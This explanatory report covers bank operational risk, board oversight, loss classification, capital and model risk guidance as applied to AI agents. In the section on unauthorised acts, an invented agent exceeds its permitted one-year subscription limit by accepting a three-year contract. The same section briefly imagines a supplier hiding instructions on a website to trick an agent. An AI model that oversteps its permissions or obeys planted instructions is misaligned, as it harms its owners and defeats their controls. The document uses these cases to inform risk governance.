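# Operational Risk and Board Oversight Frameworks for Automated Decision Systems

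## Operational risk, compliance review and board oversight: the basic terms

An organisation controls software that makes decisions on its behalf mainly through operational risk management, compliance review and board oversight. Operational risk managers assess what could go wrong in running the business and how large the losses would be. Compliance staff check whether the business obeys the law and its own rules. The board decides how much risk the organisation will accept and checks whether managers stay within that limit. Organisations developed these practices for human staff and now apply them to software as well.

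Much of the vocabulary and the most detailed rules come from banking. The Basel Committee is the main international standard-setter for bank regulation. Its guidance, *Corporate governance* (2026), gives the reason at the outset, which is that weak governance at an important bank can spread trouble to other banks and the wider economy. The guidance also puts depositors' interests ahead of shareholders', particularly at retail banks, so supervisors have grounds to look closely at how a bank runs itself.

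Banks have had international principles for managing operational risk since 2003. The Basel Committee revised them in 2011 to include lessons from the financial crisis, and again in 2021 in *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk*. The Basel Committee (2026) has since published a consolidated draft of its guidance for comment, which is about three-quarters shorter than the old documents and is not intended to add new expectations. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members to implement them.

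Public authorities that use software to decide on benefits or taxes face questions about explaining decisions and handling appeals more than about losses. General company law sets the duties of directors in every industry. Some companies that build AI have boards or safety committees that help decide what the company releases.

### Automated decision systems and AI agents

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or largely determines one, with or without a person approving it. A lender's credit-scoring program is an example. It turns a credit card applicant's income, debts and payment history into a score, and the lender declines anyone below a cut-off. A staff member may have to confirm each refusal, but if they nearly always follow the score, the program still largely determines the result.

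An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, payment systems or code. Suppose an employee asks a travel-booking agent to arrange a trip to Leeds for a meeting on Thursday. Without being given a list of steps, the agent might read the employee's calendar, search for fares, compare them with the company's travel policy, buy a ticket and file the receipt.

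The two categories overlap, since an agent that chooses a train and buys the ticket has made a decision. But an agent is harder to assess than a scoring program. A reviewer can compare thousands of old credit scores with what the borrowers went on to do. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The report proposes non-binding practices that financial firms can choose from. It says an assessment of an agent has to cover whether its intermediate actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal, and that researchers are still working out how to do this. It adds that some of an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

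### Operational risk and risk appetite

The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of its capital standards for banks, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, including exposure to fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

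Operational risk includes failures in automated decisions. If a credit-scoring program reads monthly incomes as annual ones, a system has failed. If an analyst loaded the wrong file, the failure lies with a person, and perhaps also with a process that let one person load files unchecked. A flood at the data centre is an external event. According to the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), automated processes make fewer errors than manual ones but bring risks of their own. The paper also describes how banks often rate a risk twice, before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). Banks also sort their operational losses into categories and hold capital against them.

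Operational risk is defined in terms of loss, so it is useful for learning what failures cost but less useful for judging whether a lender should have refused a particular applicant. Suppose the program wrongly declines a creditworthy applicant. The applicant goes without a card, and the lender forgoes some income. Unless a fine, a settlement or some other cost follows, the refusal may never be recorded as a loss, although banks often record near misses too.

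Risk appetite is the total amount and types of risk that a board is willing to let the organisation take. Under the Basel guidance, a bank sets its risk appetite in advance and within its risk capacity, which is the most risk it could bear given its capital, controls and regulatory constraints. A written risk appetite statement records the decision, and risk limits divide the total among business lines and kinds of risk. The meaning of "risk tolerance" is less settled. The Basel Committee uses it for the variation around the appetite that a bank will accept, whereas the Financial Stability Board uses it for the boundaries of specific risks.

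A board can express its risk appetite in words as well as numbers. The Financial Stability Board suggests that boards could list prohibited uses of AI, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. A numerical appetite usually applies to a total. If a company's software makes 50,000 payments a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes five bad payments a year. The board may sensibly accept this error rate if the five payments are small and checking every payment would cost more than they do. That doesn't mean it has approved any of the five, and it would presumably have stopped each of them had it known.

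### The three lines, compliance staff and the board

The three lines model, which banks usually call the three lines of defence, divides duties among the business that takes a risk, the risk and compliance functions that challenge it, and internal audit. For the credit-scoring program, the lending department is the first line. It uses the program, sets the cut-off and is responsible for the results. Risk and compliance staff outside the department form the second line, and question whether lending managers have understood what could go wrong. Internal auditors are the third line. They examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

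The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a version of the Three Lines Model for organisations of every kind. Its *Statements of Position* include a July 2026 revision written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm's clients, reports that the revision keeps the core structure. In the earlier paper, the IIA explained that the lines are roles that operate at the same time, and that one team or even one person may combine them. It added that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of how management reaches its decisions.

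The first line ordinarily decides whether an individual loan or payment goes ahead, and internal auditors take no part in such decisions, to protect their independence. At some banks, however, the chief risk officer, who leads the second line's risk staff, sits on the committee that approves loans. The Basel Committee points out that this is awkward because an officer who helped to approve a loan may later have to criticise it. Some banks have found it better to give the officer a veto but no power to approve.

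Compliance staff belong to the second line, though at some banks part of the compliance team works inside the operational risk group. The Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026) describes compliance risk as the danger of sanctions, material financial loss or harm to reputation when a bank breaks laws, rules or codes of conduct. This includes reputational harm, which the definition of operational risk excludes. A loan refusal that cost the lender nothing could therefore still concern compliance staff if it broke a rule on treating customers fairly. Compliance staff may review a product before its launch and test a representative sample of business afterwards. Internal auditors review the compliance function, so the guidance says the two should be separate.

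The board sits above all three lines. Under the Basel guidance, it approves the strategy, takes an active part in setting the risk appetite, and selects and oversees the chief executive. Senior management runs the bank from day to day and delegates duties to staff. For the credit cards, the board might decide how much lending to riskier customers the bank wants, but it would not expect to read individual applications. Management would then choose the scoring program and agree the cut-off with the lending department.

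The guidance does ask for more than a signature. A footnote explains that "oversee" means "oversee and be satisfied with", and directors also owe legal duties in how they supervise. The board may hand functions to its committees, but it keeps the responsibility. It depends on management for most of what it knows, including reports of broken limits, failed controls and legal concerns. A single transaction is likely to reach the board only after something has gone badly wrong with it. (The split between board and management varies by country, and some countries have a separate supervisory board with no executive role.)

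### Three levels of permission

People may give permission for an automated system's action at up to three levels. At the highest, the system level, the organisation decides whether it may use the system at all. Banks following the Basel guidance have a review and approval process for new systems. The reviewers consider the inherent risks, the controls, the residual risk and how the bank will monitor the system in use.

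The next level is the class level, which covers the classes of action the system may take. A rule at this level identifies actions by features that someone can specify beforehand, such as the kind of transaction, the recipient or the amount. The Financial Stability Board's examples for agents include prohibiting some actions outright, requiring human approval for others and denying an agent direct access to payment systems. Some banks now "certify" an agent, meaning they review it, approve it for use within set boundaries and record those boundaries in an inventory. This certification gives permission at both the system level and the class level.

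The question at the action level is whether the agent should take one action on one occasion, such as buying this ticket today, given what is true today.

Approval at one level does not settle the next, because people give it at different times and on different evidence. Suppose a company has tested and approved the travel-booking agent and allowed it to buy standard-class train tickets for up to £150. The employee's client cancels Thursday's meeting by telephone. The calendar still shows the meeting, so an hour later the agent buys a £90 ticket to Leeds. The approval of the agent may have been sound, since the testers wanted to know how it would behave across many trips. The £150 rule may be sensible too, since neither the testers nor the person who wrote the rule could have known about the call.

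A good purchase can also break a rule. A £170 ticket might be the right purchase when a client has an emergency, but the rule would stop the agent from buying it. An employee who buys the correct ticket with a tool that the company never approved has still broken a system-level rule.

Better rules would solve only part of the company's problem. A rule requiring the agent to confirm every meeting with the organiser before paying would have caught the trip to Leeds. However, each rule tests only features that somebody thought of beforehand, and it works only if the information it tests is correct. Extra rules also delay more of the purchases that should go ahead.

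A firm can also have a person approve every action. The Financial Stability Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. But it considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical once a firm uses agents widely. For payments, it suggests requiring human approval or a second authorisation above a certain value. Below that value, an agent might act on its class-level permission alone, and people might review the payment only afterwards, if at all.

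### The £9,400 payment

The following case is invented, but impersonation fraud is fairly common, and the Financial Stability Board warns that AI-generated text, audio and video can make it more convincing.

A company uses an AI agent to handle purchasing. The agent may pay approved suppliers up to £10,000. A fraudster impersonates one of these suppliers by email and tricks the company into replacing the supplier's bank details with those of an account the fraudster controls. The agent then pays £9,400 into that account. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the agent should not have made the payment.

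## How operational risk frameworks classify losses and set capital for them

If the company that paid £9,400 to a fraudster were a bank, its operational risk staff would have four main tools for understanding the purchasing agent: risk and control self-assessment, key risk indicators, scenario analysis and loss data collection. Banks usually use these in a cycle. For example, a loss may lead staff to lower their rating of a control, which may then need its own indicator.

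### Self-assessments, indicators, scenarios and loss data

In a risk and control self-assessment, the people who run a process list what could go wrong, rate each risk, and rate the controls meant to contain it. For the purchasing agent, one risk would be a payment to the wrong account. The controls might be the list of approved suppliers, the £10,000 limit and a rule that someone telephones a supplier before changing its bank details. If staff thought the telephone check worked, they might rate the remaining risk as low, and that rating would cover every payment until the next assessment, perhaps a year later. The fraud would show that the rating was too low.

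An assessment can also record how much freedom an agent has. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose scoring each agent at a financial institution for impact and autonomy. An agent that only looks up information scores 1 out of 10 for impact, while one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The purchasing agent would probably score 4 for autonomy, the level at which staff see exceptions but not routine actions.

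A key risk indicator is a number that managers watch because it may give early warning of losses. For the purchasing agent, they might count the changes to suppliers' bank details each week, or the payments that staff later reverse. A jump from five changes a week to 30 should prompt an investigation, but the count would not reveal one fraudulent change among the usual five.

In scenario analysis, experts describe a severe event that has not happened at the bank and estimate its likelihood and cost. They might imagine a fraudster getting 40 suppliers' bank details changed just before a holiday weekend. If the agent then made a £9,400 payment for each supplier, the bank would lose £376,000. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, an article for risk managers, recommends scenario workshops for each of a firm's more important agents. Participants might notice that the agent cannot tell a genuine change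 of details from a false one, and ask for a new control. But they would be discussing a type of payment rather than a particular one, because none of the £9,400 payments would exist yet.

Only loss data collection deals with events that have happened. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the part of its capital standards that covers operational losses, lists what a bank must record. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets. The record includes the gross loss, any money recovered, a description of the causes, and the dates when the event occurred, the bank discovered it and the loss entered the accounts. The description should be more detailed for larger losses, so records of small losses may explain little about their causes.

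A loss normally enters the data for the capital calculation only if it is at least €20,000 after recoveries. National supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. The £9,400 payment is well below the threshold, although a bank may record smaller losses for its own use.

Losses with a common root cause count as one event. This matters for software, which can repeat a fault very quickly. If a bad update made the agent send 300 wrong payments of £9,400 each, the bank would have to record a single loss of £2.82m, even though every payment was below the threshold.

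### Basel's seven event types

Supervisors may ask a bank to sort its past losses into seven event types. In the table below, the examples involving automated systems are invented.

| Event type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts of a type intended to defraud, steal or get round the law or company policy, involving at least one internal party | An employee instructs a payment agent to pay the employee's own account |
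| External fraud | Acts by a third party of a type intended to defraud, steal or get round the law | A fraudster impersonates a supplier and the agent pays |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, injury claims and discrimination | A program that ranks staff for promotion marks down older employees |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures to meet obligations to clients, and flawed products | A chatbot recommends unsuitable investments |
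| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters and other events that damage property | A flood destroys the servers that run an agent |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interruptions to business and failures of systems | A software fault stops all payments for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, and problems with trading counterparties and suppliers | A program pays the same invoice twice |

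Each type has subcategories, most with their own examples. The £9,400 payment is easy to classify because an outsider committed fraud, but an agent's unauthorised act is harder when no person intended it.

### Where an agent's unauthorised act belongs

Suppose a bank allows an agent to buy software subscriptions lasting up to a year. The agent finds a lower monthly price on a three-year contract and accepts it. No employee wanted this or knew about it, and the bank pays €300,000 to get out of the contract.

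"Unauthorised activity" is a subcategory of internal fraud. The Basel Committee gives three examples: intentionally unreported transactions, intentional mismarking of positions (misstating the value of trading holdings) and "Transaction type unauthorised (with monetary loss)". The last does not mention intent, and it fits the three-year contract fairly well. The definition of internal fraud also refers to acts "of a type intended to" get round company policy, among other things. A bank could read this as referring to the kind of act, regardless of anyone's actual intent at the time.

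That reading is strained, though, because internal fraud has to involve an internal party. This ordinarily means a person or an organisation, and the agent is neither. The bank would also be recording a fraud without anyone it could accuse of committing it.

"Model / system misoperation" fits better. It is an example under execution, delivery and process management, alongside data entry errors and missed deadlines. The standard does not define "misoperation", but the word could cover both a person running a system wrongly and a system malfunctioning. It would also fit runaway trading software, such as the system at the American firm Knight Capital that sent large numbers of unintended orders in 2012.

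Two similar-sounding examples belong to other event types. "Model errors" appears under clients, products and business practices, in the group for product flaws, so it fits a faulty model that harms customers. "Software" appears under business disruption and system failures, and fits a crash better than a contract that the agent completed without technical trouble.

The cause of a loss can change its category. If an employee had typed "three years" into the agent's settings by mistake, the loss would be a data entry error. If the supplier had hidden instructions on its website to trick the agent into accepting, the bank would have a good case for classifying the loss as external fraud. Execution, delivery and process management is the sensible default when nobody intended the act. But the contract is then recorded in the same category as duplicate invoices, and an analyst who searches the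 loss data for unauthorised activity will not find it.

### Proposals for new categories

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, has drafted a more detailed classification in its *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). The draft keeps the top-level event types in line with existing EU law, but it further specifies the categories beneath them and adds "attributes". An attribute marks a cause or characteristic that losses of different types may share, according to *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* from ORX, an association through which banks and insurers pool loss data. The final version includes an attribute for cyber risk. Experts quoted in *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, from the trade publication Risk.net, expect the attributes to help banks track losses connected with AI. The EBA has submitted its final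 draft to the European Commission, according to its page *Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk loss*.

Narayanan and Nagaraj go further and treat "Agency Risk" as a category of its own. They argue that agents choose their tools as they work, delegate to other agents, and can cause a loss before anyone reviews what they did. An error in one agent can also spread to others that depend on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, a failure in one led the system to block the six that depended on it, while the other ten kept running. The simulation tested the containment of failures and involved no real losses, so it is weak evidence for a new loss category. Agency Risk may be more useful in a self-assessment, where staff describe hazards, than in a database of past loss events.

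Other proposals stay closer to the existing lists. Deloitte's *AI and operational risk in banking* sorts the effects of AI into existing ORX event types. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* separates the causes of an agent's failure from the event itself and from its impacts, and suggests the Basel list as a reference that firms can adapt. The Basel Committee amended its operational risk standard in March 2026, but the amendment concerned rental income from investment properties, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026).

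An eighth event type would overlap with most of the existing seven, because an agent can be involved in a fraud, a processing error or bad advice to a client. A bank could avoid this overlap by flagging losses within the existing types, as the Basel Committee already suggests for losses that may stem from climate risks. One flag could mark losses that an agent caused, and another could mark actions outside the agent's authority. The three-year contract would then stay under execution, delivery and process management, and an analyst could still find it by its flag.

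### The capital formula

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Basel formula for operational risk starts with the size of the business and then adjusts for past losses.

The business indicator measures a bank's size. The bank calculates it from its financial statements, using three-year averages of income and expenses from interest, leases, dividends and services, and of trading and other financial gains and losses. The business indicator component (BIC) is 12% of the first €1bn of the indicator, 15% of the amount between €1bn and €30bn, and 18% of any amount above €30bn. The rates rise on the assumption that operational risk grows faster than the business.

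The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years, after recoveries. The bank compares it with the BIC to get the internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Capital = BIC × ILM

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When the loss component equals the BIC, the expression in brackets equals e and the multiplier is 1. Higher losses raise the multiplier, but slowly, because of the logarithm. For the multiplier to reach 2, and so double the capital requirement, the loss component would have to be nearly nine times the BIC. A bank with no recorded losses would have a multiplier of about 0.54, so it would still hold capital equal to a little over half of the BIC.

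Banks with an indicator of €1bn or less normally use a multiplier of 1. Larger banks whose loss records are too poor to use do the same, unless their supervisors impose a higher multiplier.

This calculation excludes some losses caused by automated systems. If a faulty credit-scoring program approves borrowers who then default, the bank leaves those losses out of its operational loss data when its capital for credit risk already accounts for them. However, market losses caused by an operational failure count as operational losses, so a faulty trading program can affect the multiplier.

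### A worked example

A bank with a business indicator of €5bn has a BIC of €720m (12% of €1bn plus 15% of €4bn). If its operational losses have averaged €48m a year, its loss component is also €720m and the multiplier is 1.

One additional loss of €240m, spread over ten years, raises the average annual loss by €24m. This assumes the business indicator stays at €5bn, although in practice a large operational loss could change it.

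| | Before | After the €240m loss |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | €720m | €720m |
| Average annual losses | €48m | €72m |
| Loss component | €720m | €1,080m |
| Multiplier | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Capital requirement | €720m | €815m |

The requirement rises by about €95m, so the bank must fund more of its business with capital. Unlike with a fine, the bank keeps the money. The loss usually stays in the average for ten years.

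The €95m would be the same whether an agent had exceeded its authority or carried out a transaction the board had approved. It would also be the same if the bank had suffered 2,400 losses of €100,000 instead of the one large loss. An unauthorised trade that made money would not add to the losses.

The cause of a loss can affect the capital requirement only when a bank asks its supervisor to exclude the loss because it is no longer relevant. The Basel Committee expects such exclusions to be rare, and the loss must normally have been in the data for a minimum period, such as three years. The supervisor considers whether the same cause could arise elsewhere in the bank. Suppose the €240m loss happened because an agent had access to accounts it should not have had. Retiring that agent would not be enough if other agents got their access the same way.

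### Which countries count past losses

National supervisors may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that capital depends only on the business indicator. Australia leaves out loss history, while Canada includes it, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Like Australia, the European Union bases the requirement on the business indicator component alone, according to Mondaq's *EBA final reports on RTS and ITS on operational risk under CRR*. South Africa uses both business indicators and past losses, according to the *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025) page of BLSA's reform tracker.

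In Australia or the European Union, the requirement for the bank in the example would therefore stay at €720m after the €240m loss, as long as its business indicator did not change. Under the Basel standard, the bank would still have to publish its annual losses for the past ten years, so investors and supervisors could see the increase.

The United States is close to making the same choice. Its largest banks now calculate their capital in two ways, one of which uses their own models of operational risk. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies proposed a single calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) says the new calculation would set operational risk capital in line with business volume, with adjustments for activities, such as investment management, where the agencies have observed lower operational risk.

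A 2023 proposal would have set a minimum of 1 for the loss multiplier, so past losses could only have raised a bank's capital requirement. The agencies have now dropped the multiplier, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The new rule would be compulsory only for the largest banks, currently nine groups. The agencies estimate that the rule and their other planned changes would together raise these groups' common equity requirement for operational risk from $113bn to $130bn.

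Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* notes that banks would still have to collect and report loss data and keep an operational risk function independent of the business lines. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint trades comment on regulatory capital and standardized approach* (2026), bank trade groups ask for a lower charge, set at a uniform 12% rate, because the Federal Reserve's stress tests already make banks hold capital against operational losses.

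The March proposal had no effective date, and the consultation closed in June. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

### The case for pricing by loss size, and its limits

The best argument for basing capital on losses is that capital protects depositors, and a €240m loss weakens a bank by the same amount whether or not anyone authorised the action that caused it. If supervisors reduced the requirement for losses from authorised actions, a bank that had approved many bad transactions would hold too little capital.

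Losses are also easier to check than opinions about risk. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) supports the American plan to stop using banks' internal models to set operational risk capital. The board, a private body that promotes ways of measuring operational risk, points out that severe losses are too rare to test such models well. Similar banks could therefore face quite different requirements because their modellers made different assumptions.

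Past losses also have some predictive value. The board cites a 2023 study by Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis, published in a Federal Reserve research series, which found that a bank's past operational losses help to predict its future ones, even after allowing for many of its financial characteristics. This is probably because losses reflect things that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of controls and the bank's attitude to risk. The finding counts against setting the multiplier to 1, which discards this information. But the study also found that the frequency of losses generally predicts future losses better than their severity does, and the Basel multiplier does not reflect that difference because it depends only on the total.

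The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether someone should have permitted the action. A properly approved payment can lose money because the supplier goes bankrupt the next day. But if an agent sends €10m to the wrong account and the bank recovers all of it, the net loss is zero.

Harm to customers does not always count as an operational loss. Suppose a billing program overcharges 50,000 customers, and the bank refunds them all within the same accounting period. Under the Basel standard, the refunds are not an operational loss, even though each customer went without the money for a while. Similarly, when a contractor pays for harm caused by a service it runs for the bank, the amount it pays is not a loss to the bank.

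The Risk Accounting Standards Board has a different objection, that neither business volume nor past losses show the current state of a bank's controls. It compares two payment platforms with similar income and transaction volumes. One runs on ageing technology, depends on manual checks and has unresolved critical audit findings. The other has well-tested automated controls, and its staff fix problems on time. A formula based on business volume may treat the two alike. Loss history may not distinguish them either if the first platform has been lucky or has only recently deteriorated.

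The board wants the American agencies to run a pilot in which banks report control test results, overdue repairs, near misses and evidence of who reviewed and approved what. The agencies would check whether these indicators help to predict losses, and the results would not change any bank's capital. Near-miss reports could include events missing from the loss data, such as an unauthorised payment that an employee stopped in time. The approval records would show who approved an agent's payment limit.

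## Model approval and validation

Banks collect loss data after something has gone wrong, but they do more of their checking in advance when the software is a quantitative model, such as a credit-scoring program. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. To control this risk, a bank defines each model's purpose, tests the model, has experts challenge it and monitors its performance.

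The main American guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

### From stated purpose to approval

Suppose a bank wants a new model for personal loans. The developers first state its purpose, which might be to estimate the chance that a salaried applicant for a loan of up to £25,000 will default within a year. They then choose data and tests to suit that purpose. If the bank later wanted to score self-employed applicants, whose incomes vary more, it should do further analysis first.

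The developers then test the model on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it (out-of-sample testing) and on borrowers from another period (out-of-time testing). A model can fit its original data well by picking up coincidences, and these tests show whether it also predicts accurately on other data. The developers may also try other assumptions and methods, and check the data for errors.

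Reviewers then validate the model by assessing its reliability and limits. They examine its design, assumptions and data, as well as the developers' test results. If the model is too complex to follow step by step, they may compare its results with those of another model. A bank that buys a model may never see the code or data behind it, but the agencies still consider validation important.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it, and have the influence to get it changed. Challenge is not effective if, for example, a junior analyst finds a serious flaw and the head of lending can ignore it.

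How thorough approval and validation should be depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of a loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the model is used for and how important that use is. A model used to decide on £2bn of loans has high exposure. One that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement may be material because of its purpose, even if the portfolio is small. For a model that forecasts how many people will visit a branch, the bank might only keep a record of it and check occasionally whether it has become more important.

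Materiality describes a model's use as a whole. A £5,000 loan could ruin one borrower and make no difference to it.

If the validators are satisfied, the bank approves the model for its stated use, perhaps with conditions, such as requiring a lending officer to review loans above £15,000. Validation normally comes before first use. When the business need is urgent, a bank may use the model before validation, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest that it explain the model's limitations to those concerned and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

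### Monitoring and restriction

Once the model is in use, the bank does outcomes analysis, comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers actually do. The invented results below group a year's 10,000 loans by predicted default rate.

| Predicted default rate | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 57 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 94 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 81 |
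| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 232 |

Some difference between expected and actual defaults is normal, because even an excellent model cannot predict exactly who will default. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation for the riskiest group is about 7 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). Its 81 defaults are more than four standard deviations above the expected 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. The other two groups are well within the normal range. But a recession can make many borrowers default together, so the bank would look at the economy before concluding that the model is wrong.

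The bank could recalibrate the model, adjust its results by hand or have the developers rebuild it. In the meantime, it might refuse loans to anyone in the riskiest group. That may well be sensible, but 919 of the 1,000 borrowers in the group did not default. The bank would turn away similar applicants because of the group's performance, without finding fault with any particular loan.

### One loan that breaches lending policy

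Suppose the bank fixes the model, and the next year's results are good, with 200 defaults predicted among 10,000 loans and 205 occurring. But the bank's lending policy forbids any loan that would take a borrower's debt payments above 45% of income, and one of the 10,000 borrowers is at 52%. This borrower has repaid every past debt on time, so the model predicts a default risk of only 1.5%. The lending software approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 4%, so the bank makes the loan.

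The model's 1.5% estimate may be good. Outcomes analysis will count the loan as a success if the borrower repays and as one of the 205 defaults otherwise. Neither result would reveal the breach, because outcomes analysis measures how well predictions match defaults, not whether the bank's policy allowed the loan. The bank also expects some prediction error, whereas the 45% limit applies to every loan.

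An automatic check should catch this loan after the model produces its score and before the bank releases the money. The check would divide the borrower's debt payments by income and, if the result is above 45%, stop the loan or refer it to someone with authority to make exceptions. The lending department, as the first line of defense, should be responsible for the check.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers the score but not the check that decides whether this loan may go ahead, so the bank has to test the check under its ordinary software controls.

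Validators might still have prevented the breach by running invented applicants with heavy debts through the whole lending process, rather than testing only the score. They would have found that nothing enforced the 45% limit. Compliance staff could also find the loan afterwards, but a random sample of 200 loans would have only a 2% chance of including it. Even a working check depends on accurate data. If the borrower had overstated their income, the ratio might have come out at 40% and the loan would have passed.

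### What changed in April 2026

SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the timing under SR 26-2 depends on the model and on practical constraints.

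The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30bn in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew older material, including the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The agencies state that failing to comply with SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. So if a bank never validated its loan model, an examiner could not object merely because the bank departed from the guidance. The examiner would presumably have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law.

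The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, such as a purchasing agent, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a credit-scoring model built with machine learning. Under footnote 3, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on anything excluded, so a bank still has to govern its AI agents.

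### The promised request for information

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask banks "in the near future" about their use of AI, including AI agents. The law firm Orrick (2026) still described this as a plan in May. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request since. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists other joint proposals by the agencies but not this request.

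Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and have not required specific practices. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

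On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Despite the title, it covers ordinary uses of AI in banks, such as payments and customer service. The OCC (2026) says that it took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order, and that the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

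*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework shows what examiners may look for. Before deploying an agent, a bank may record its purpose, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Such monitoring would help with the 52% loan if the bank counted policy breaches among those events.

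### Guidance in the UK and Canada

The UK and Canada have not made the same exclusion. The UK's guidance, SS1/23, comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it could cover a language model that sorts customers' complaints by seriousness. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if these do not count as models.

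Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers both banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. A large bank operating in Canada, the UK and the US may therefore have to apply model risk guidance to an AI agent in Toronto and London, but only its general governance practices in New York.

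Wider coverage alone would not solve the problem of the 52% loan. Like SR 26-2, both documents are mainly about whether a model is sound, suits its purpose and keeps performing well, so a bank that followed either would still need a separate check on the borrower's debts.

### The dispute over excluding agents

The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 did not fit large language models and that banks' attempts to apply it were slowing careful adoption, but it criticizes regulators for removing the framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring. But when an error spreads between several agents, it may be unclear who is responsible. The article cites a Deloitte survey in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature governance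 for them. The survey covered companies in general, so it may understate how well prepared banks are.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve defends the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), arguing that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. She expects banks' other risk management practices to support the use of agents. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) had already published a related argument that supervisors should focus more on the outcomes of generative AI than on processes, and should keep adapting.

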